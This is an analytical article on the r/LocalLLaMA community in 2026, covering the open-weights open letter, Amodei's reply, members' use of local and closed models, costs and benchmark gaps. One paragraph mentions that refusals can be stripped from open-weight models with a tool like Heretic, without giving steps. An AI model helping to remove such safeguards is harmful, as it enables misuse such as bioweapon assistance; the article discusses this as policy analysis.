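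Reports had suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, used his first post on X to share an open letter defending open-weight models. Fortune (2026) counted 25 companies behind it at the start, including Microsoft and Palantir. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) put the number at more than 270 by 3 August, including the makers of Ollama, LM Studio and Unsloth, tools for running or adapting models at home.

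The signatories admitted that developers can't control model weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, but accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a legitimate concern.

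*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI as a later signer. Google also signed, and Anthropic was the only leading lab that did not. The contrast makes OpenAI look somewhat more open than it was, since signing did not oblige it to release anything and its business still depended on closed models. Commenters on the forum noticed a similar gap between Meta's public position and its products. A thread that week about Mark Zuckerberg's essay praising open AI drew the reply that "his models are now closed-source" and a request for a new Llama.

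Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would shield companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals or hostile governments. Instead, he wanted tighter limits on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he feared that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

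The most popular answer on record is a thread whose poster accused Anthropic, in the title, of seeking a ban through "mandatory requirements they will probably never be able to meet". AINews (2026) lists its activity as 1,893, under a heading that again merges r/LocalLLaMA with r/localLLM. Whether the accusation is fair depends on which models would need testing and what they would have to do to pass, and Amodei's statement specifies neither. He did welcome industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Such an exemption would probably cover most models that fit on an ordinary home computer.

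The requirement would be harder to meet for the strongest open models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which a few enthusiasts were already running at home, very slowly. If the test were whether a model can give serious help with a biological weapon, a closed model with that ability might pass, because its maker can block such requests and watch for attempts to get around the block. An equally capable open-weight model should fail, because anyone can strip out its refusals with a tool like Heretic. The requirement would therefore ban releasing the weights of such models in practice, even if the law never used the word "ban". Less capable open models can pass, as gpt-oss in effect did in OpenAI's own tests. The title is therefore too sweeping about the models of 2026, but it could prove right about later ones unless someone finds a way to prevent users from removing safeguards. Amodei mentioned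 research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might help.

Amodei was also vague about foreign models. He wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. If the party refused, American officials could either leave untested Chinese models alone or forbid people to use them. The second option is close to the ban he had just rejected. He didn't specify which he would choose, and members who depend on Chinese models have good reason to ask.

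Some commenters used the same argument against Anthropic. They said that if competitors can copy Claude's abilities through ordinary access, then keeping its weights private doesn't contain those abilities either, and perhaps Claude should face restrictions too. Amodei's own account of distillation supports their claim about private weights. Their point about restrictions is a weaker objection than they thought, because he had asked for the same tests for closed models.

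Another thread, with an activity of 1,042, asked whether Amodei had just said that "closed-weights, in-secret models are worse than open-weights ones". In a sense he had, because he wrote that "the most dangerous model may be one that is trained in secret", but in the same sentence he described that model as one given only to the Chinese army and security ministry, for drones, surveillance and repression. His main fear was that authoritarian governments would have the most powerful AI, and he said that open weights were irrelevant to that. He treated the misuse of released models as a separate and secondary danger. Commenters who read the passage as a slip, or as hypocrisy about Claude, missed this context, although they could fairly have welcomed the passage as a concession that openness was not his chief worry.

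One commenter objected that the American military already does the things Amodei feared from China. That is a better challenge, because Amodei would have to explain why the danger depends on which government has the model. Anthropic had at least applied some of the same concern to the United States. In February the Pentagon blacklisted the company after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

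## What members use, and why many still pay for closed models

Some of the members who make these complaints certainly pay for Claude and ChatGPT anyway, which gives critics an obvious retort. No known survey of the forum's members shows how many do.

### What members report using

The closest thing to a poll is an August 2026 thread that asked members which open-weight models they preferred, what hardware they had and what they used the models for, according to Daily News' *Reddit's r/LocalLLaMA Community Surveys Best Local LLMs for August 2026* (2026). Members could have answered truthfully without mentioning closed models, even if they did all their paid work in Claude Code.

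Daily News' *Reddit Thread Explores Real-World Usage and Preferences for Local LLMs* describes members who combined local models with OpenRouter, which passes requests to hundreds of hosted models, and with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which they used for professional work. Daily News' *Reddit Thread Explores Why Users Choose Exclusive Local AI Models* covers people who run only local models and reject subscriptions to OpenAI or Anthropic. These local-only users mostly wanted help with coding, writing and analysing personal data. A thread asking why people use only local models will attract those who do, so we can't judge either group's size from these threads.

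Lee and colleagues labelled 21 passages as "mixed use". One member kept sensitive material on local models and used ChatGPT "when I just want quick answers for not important things". As with refusals, the count is probably too low because of the threads they chose.

In the survey behind Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 50% of developers used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. Members of r/LocalLLaMA presumably lean further towards open models, but many probably use both.

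### Local models against Claude Code

On 24 April 2026, the forum took Anthropic's post-mortem on Claude Code as proof that people need local models. Four days later, a member posted "I'm done with using local LLMs for coding", which reached a score of 618, according to AI Signal (2026). The poster used Claude Code at work and had spent several weeks testing Qwen 27B and Gemma 4 31B, two of the best models for a home computer. According to AI Signal's summary, the local models made poor decisions and often failed when using tools such as a file editor, so the poster lost a lot of time.

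The Lurk Report's *Local LLMs are ready for real work. The trust model is not* quotes some of the replies. One commenter with a similar experience suspected that "this subreddit gave me some unrealistic expectations". Another complained that the poster left out the hardware, the model settings and the surrounding software.

That objection has merit. A coding agent needs a harness, the program that gives a model access to files and commands, and the harness relies on other software to run the model. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, called this "a long chain of components" from different developers and thought it very likely that something in a user's chain was still subtly broken. A fault in any component can make the model seem less capable than it is. In May another member introduced SmallCode, a harness for small models, and argued that Claude Code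 and its rivals are designed for large models and fail with small ones. AI Signal (2026) reports that SmallCode scored 87% on its developer's own benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, while a popular alternative scored 75% with models more than three times that size.

Still, someone deciding whether to cancel Claude cares more about the result than about which component is to blame. Several people had settled on dividing the work between local and closed models. In May, a user of the sister forum r/LocalLLM reported that Qwen3.6-27B now handled routine coding but that, in AI Signal's (2026) words, "hard architectural work still goes to Claude". In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in June, Gerganov said he had been using the same model almost daily for "small mundane tasks".

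A post in AI Signal's April digest, which doesn't name the forum it came from, said Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 could replace Claude Opus 4.7 for about 85% of tasks. But Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, so most people who switch to it will rent access from a provider.

### What put members off in the study

The complaints that Lee and colleagues collected before February 2025 began with installation. One user ran Firefox on a private computer and could not see why a language model should be harder to run. This user found that Ollama was not available for Windows and had to be started by typing commands, then gave up and called it "a usability nightmare". Others described a steep learning curve and instructions scattered over many GitHub pages, whereas ChatGPT needs only a browser.

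Language was a problem for fewer members, but a serious one for them. A Finnish speaker knew of only one open-weight model that was good at Finnish, and it had over 300 billion parameters. This member wrote that most other open models mainly supported English or Chinese.

The researchers concluded that open models lagged behind closed ones in general ability but could beat them at particular tasks. However, they labeled 12 passages in which members said open models were better and 11 in which members said closed models were. One member who rated closed models higher was still waiting for a local model to match OpenAI's $200 plan and said that not even DeepSeek's did.

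Mozilla's survey suggests that, for developers, running the models remains a bigger obstacle than their quality. Of about 1,400 respondents, 27% named the cost of computing as a challenge and 23% named the complexity of deployment, but only 17% said performance was not good enough. Forum members may find deployment easier than most, since many do it for fun.

### When a home machine pays for itself

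Two members in the study calculated the cost of running models at home and got very different answers. The first spent $20 on electricity to process 8 billion tokens, which would have cost $400 through the cheapest API. That is $0.0025 per million tokens at home, compared with $0.05 through the API. At a saving of $380 per job, a hypothetical $3,000 machine would pay for itself after about eight such jobs.

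The second member considered a laptop with Apple's M4 chip. It would have to run a small model non-stop "at its absolute limit" for six years before it became cheaper than paying for one of OpenAI's models.

Both could be right, because the first member was processing many texts at once. If electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and the machine draws 400 watts, $20 pays for about two weeks of use. The machine would have to process nearly 7,000 tokens a second to get through 8 billion in that time. A home computer is far slower than that when writing a single answer, but a graphics card can work on hundreds of texts together, fetching the model's weights from memory once and applying them to the whole batch. A small model is faster because there are fewer weights to fetch.

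A laptop holding one conversation has to fetch the weights for each token it generates. At an assumed 40 tokens a second, it would generate about 7.6 billion tokens in six years of continuous use, fewer than the first member's single job. OpenAI and Anthropic can batch requests from many customers all day, while most home machines sit idle. Members understood this well, and Lee and colleagues applied the label "economies of scale" 54 times.

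Buying a machine may save money for someone who wants to classify millions of documents, but almost certainly won't for someone who asks a few dozen questions a day. The calculation is different for members who already own a good graphics card for games or other work, since they pay only for electricity.

The comparison also depends on which hosted model a person would otherwise use. The $400 was the cheapest API price, and the best models cost far more. A poster on another forum, r/AIagents, estimated that running an agent on Claude Opus day and night costs about $300 a day, or $110,000 a year, according to AI Signal. The poster's own machines had cost a third of that, so they would pay for themselves in about four months. But this assumes that the local models do the same work as Opus, which the coding threads dispute.

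*AI Got Expensive. Now What?* (2026), a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, reported that the leading providers were moving customers to billing by the token, which makes heavy use more expensive and local models more attractive. Its author was sympathetic to local AI but still used Claude Code every day.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index designed to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 now led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

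The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a quoted figure depends on whether it was measured at the release date or today. Raschka also points out that the closed labs may have had private models at these levels earlier.

Mozilla's figures from September are similar. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on a related index, at 60% of the price, and Mozilla estimated that open-weight models lagged by a little over four months on long software tasks. The gap varied widely by task. Kimi K3 came first in a blind comparison of website code, but Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work, which means judges should prefer Fable's answer about 63% of the time. In a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini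 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A weakness there is a problem for coding agents, which have to keep track of a lot of text.

Few members can run the models in these comparisons at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes. The makers of Unsloth compressed it to 594 gigabytes and said it kept about 79% of its accuracy, according to AINews' *a quiet day* (2026). One enthusiast ran another compressed version on a machine with 768 gigabytes of memory and two Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards. It generated about four tokens a second and took just over four minutes to answer a question about sorting a list. It read prompts at 50 to 70 tokens a second, so 100,000 tokens of existing code would take about half an hour to read before it began its answer. A commenter suggested using it overnight to plan work for faster models.

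For most members, the relevant gap is therefore larger than three months. Mozilla found that the best model for a single server was ten points below the top of the index, and the best for a single graphics card was 23 points below. Home models have improved quickly, though. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) calculated that the score of the best open-weight model for a 128-gigabyte MacBook Pro rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same.

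### Closed models behind local ones

Members who never pay OpenAI or Anthropic may still use models derived from those companies' models. In one project that Lee and colleagues followed, members donated computing power to train several sizes of WizardVicunaLM. That model borrowed from Vicuna, whose makers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. In March 2026, AI Signal listed a version of Qwen 3.5 that was trained on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.6 and was small enough to run on a home computer.

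Once trained, a fine-tune like this runs without Anthropic, but making the next one requires access to a newer Claude. If Anthropic succeeds in stopping the large-scale distillation it reported in February 2026, hobbyists might lose a source of training data too. They could instead use only open-weight models as teachers, as another project in AI Signal's digest did. Its small models beat GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 at narrow tasks such as classification.

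Members also judge local models against closed ones. In a thread with a score of 1,671, the poster announced that Gemma 4 had beaten every model on their leaderboard "except Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2". Verum Research's *What 265 Reddit Posts Reveal About the Local LLM Community* (2026), a small analysis with no named author, counted 13 mentions of Claude, mostly as the standard for local models to beat. This is a weak form of dependence, since people can compare a model with Claude without liking Anthropic, but someone still has to pay for the comparison.

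Some members keep Anthropic's software and replace only its model. Daily AI News' *Local Claude Code with Qwen3.5 27B* records a forum thread on doing this. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach says he kept Claude Code because he had used it heavily and knew where everything was, and had OpenRouter send his requests to Kimi K3. But Claude Code is not open source, and Raschka, in *Using Local Coding Agents*, thinks it fairly safe to assume that companies optimise their models for their own harness first. Kimi K3 also works without Claude Code. In a test reported by AINews, it completed 20 of 28 tasks in Claude Code, 21 in a harness called Hermes and 22 in Moonshot's own.

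### The OpenRouter claim

A Reddit post titled "Dario Is Scared" argued that users were already leaving. According to AI Radar, the only known record of the post, the poster said Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 had overtaken Claude on OpenRouter, especially for agents, and that this explained Anthropic's hostility to open models. The post probably dates from early 2026, because Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 by late April.

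OpenRouter's figures for August 2026, which Mozilla reproduces, make the claim plausible. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens had open weights, and Chinese companies made seven of those eight. But the figures date from months after the post and can't confirm its claim about two particular models.

The data also cover only requests that pass through OpenRouter, whose customers want to switch easily between models and in many cases are probably looking for low prices. They exclude a company that buys Claude directly from Anthropic and a member who runs Qwen at home. Counting tokens also favours cheap models, because people can afford to use them more. The data show that open-weight models had become popular with OpenRouter's customers, which is some evidence of competition for Anthropic but very little evidence about r/LocalLLaMA or about what Amodei fears.

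### Whether paying is inconsistent

People can pay for a product and still object to its terms, and customers are often the first to notice when those terms get worse. When a thread reported that Anthropic had removed Claude Code from its Pro plan, the top reply, according to The Lurk Report, was "Of course, the rug pull begins lmao". That complaint makes most sense from someone who was using the plan or considering it. The member who kept sensitive material at home and asked ChatGPT everything else was acting on a worry about privacy. Some people also have no choice about what their employer uses.

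The charge would be fair against anyone who called for a boycott of "ClosedAI" in January 2025 and kept a ChatGPT subscription, but we don't know whether any of those commenters did. People who have tried both local models and Claude at work keep sending the hard parts to Claude, which also counts against members who say that local models already suffice for every task. Plenty of members know this. In spring 2026, in one of the top replies to a popular post celebrating how far local models had come, a commenter warned of a backlash when newcomers tried Qwen3.6-27B and found that it "falls far short of Sonnet, let alone Opus".
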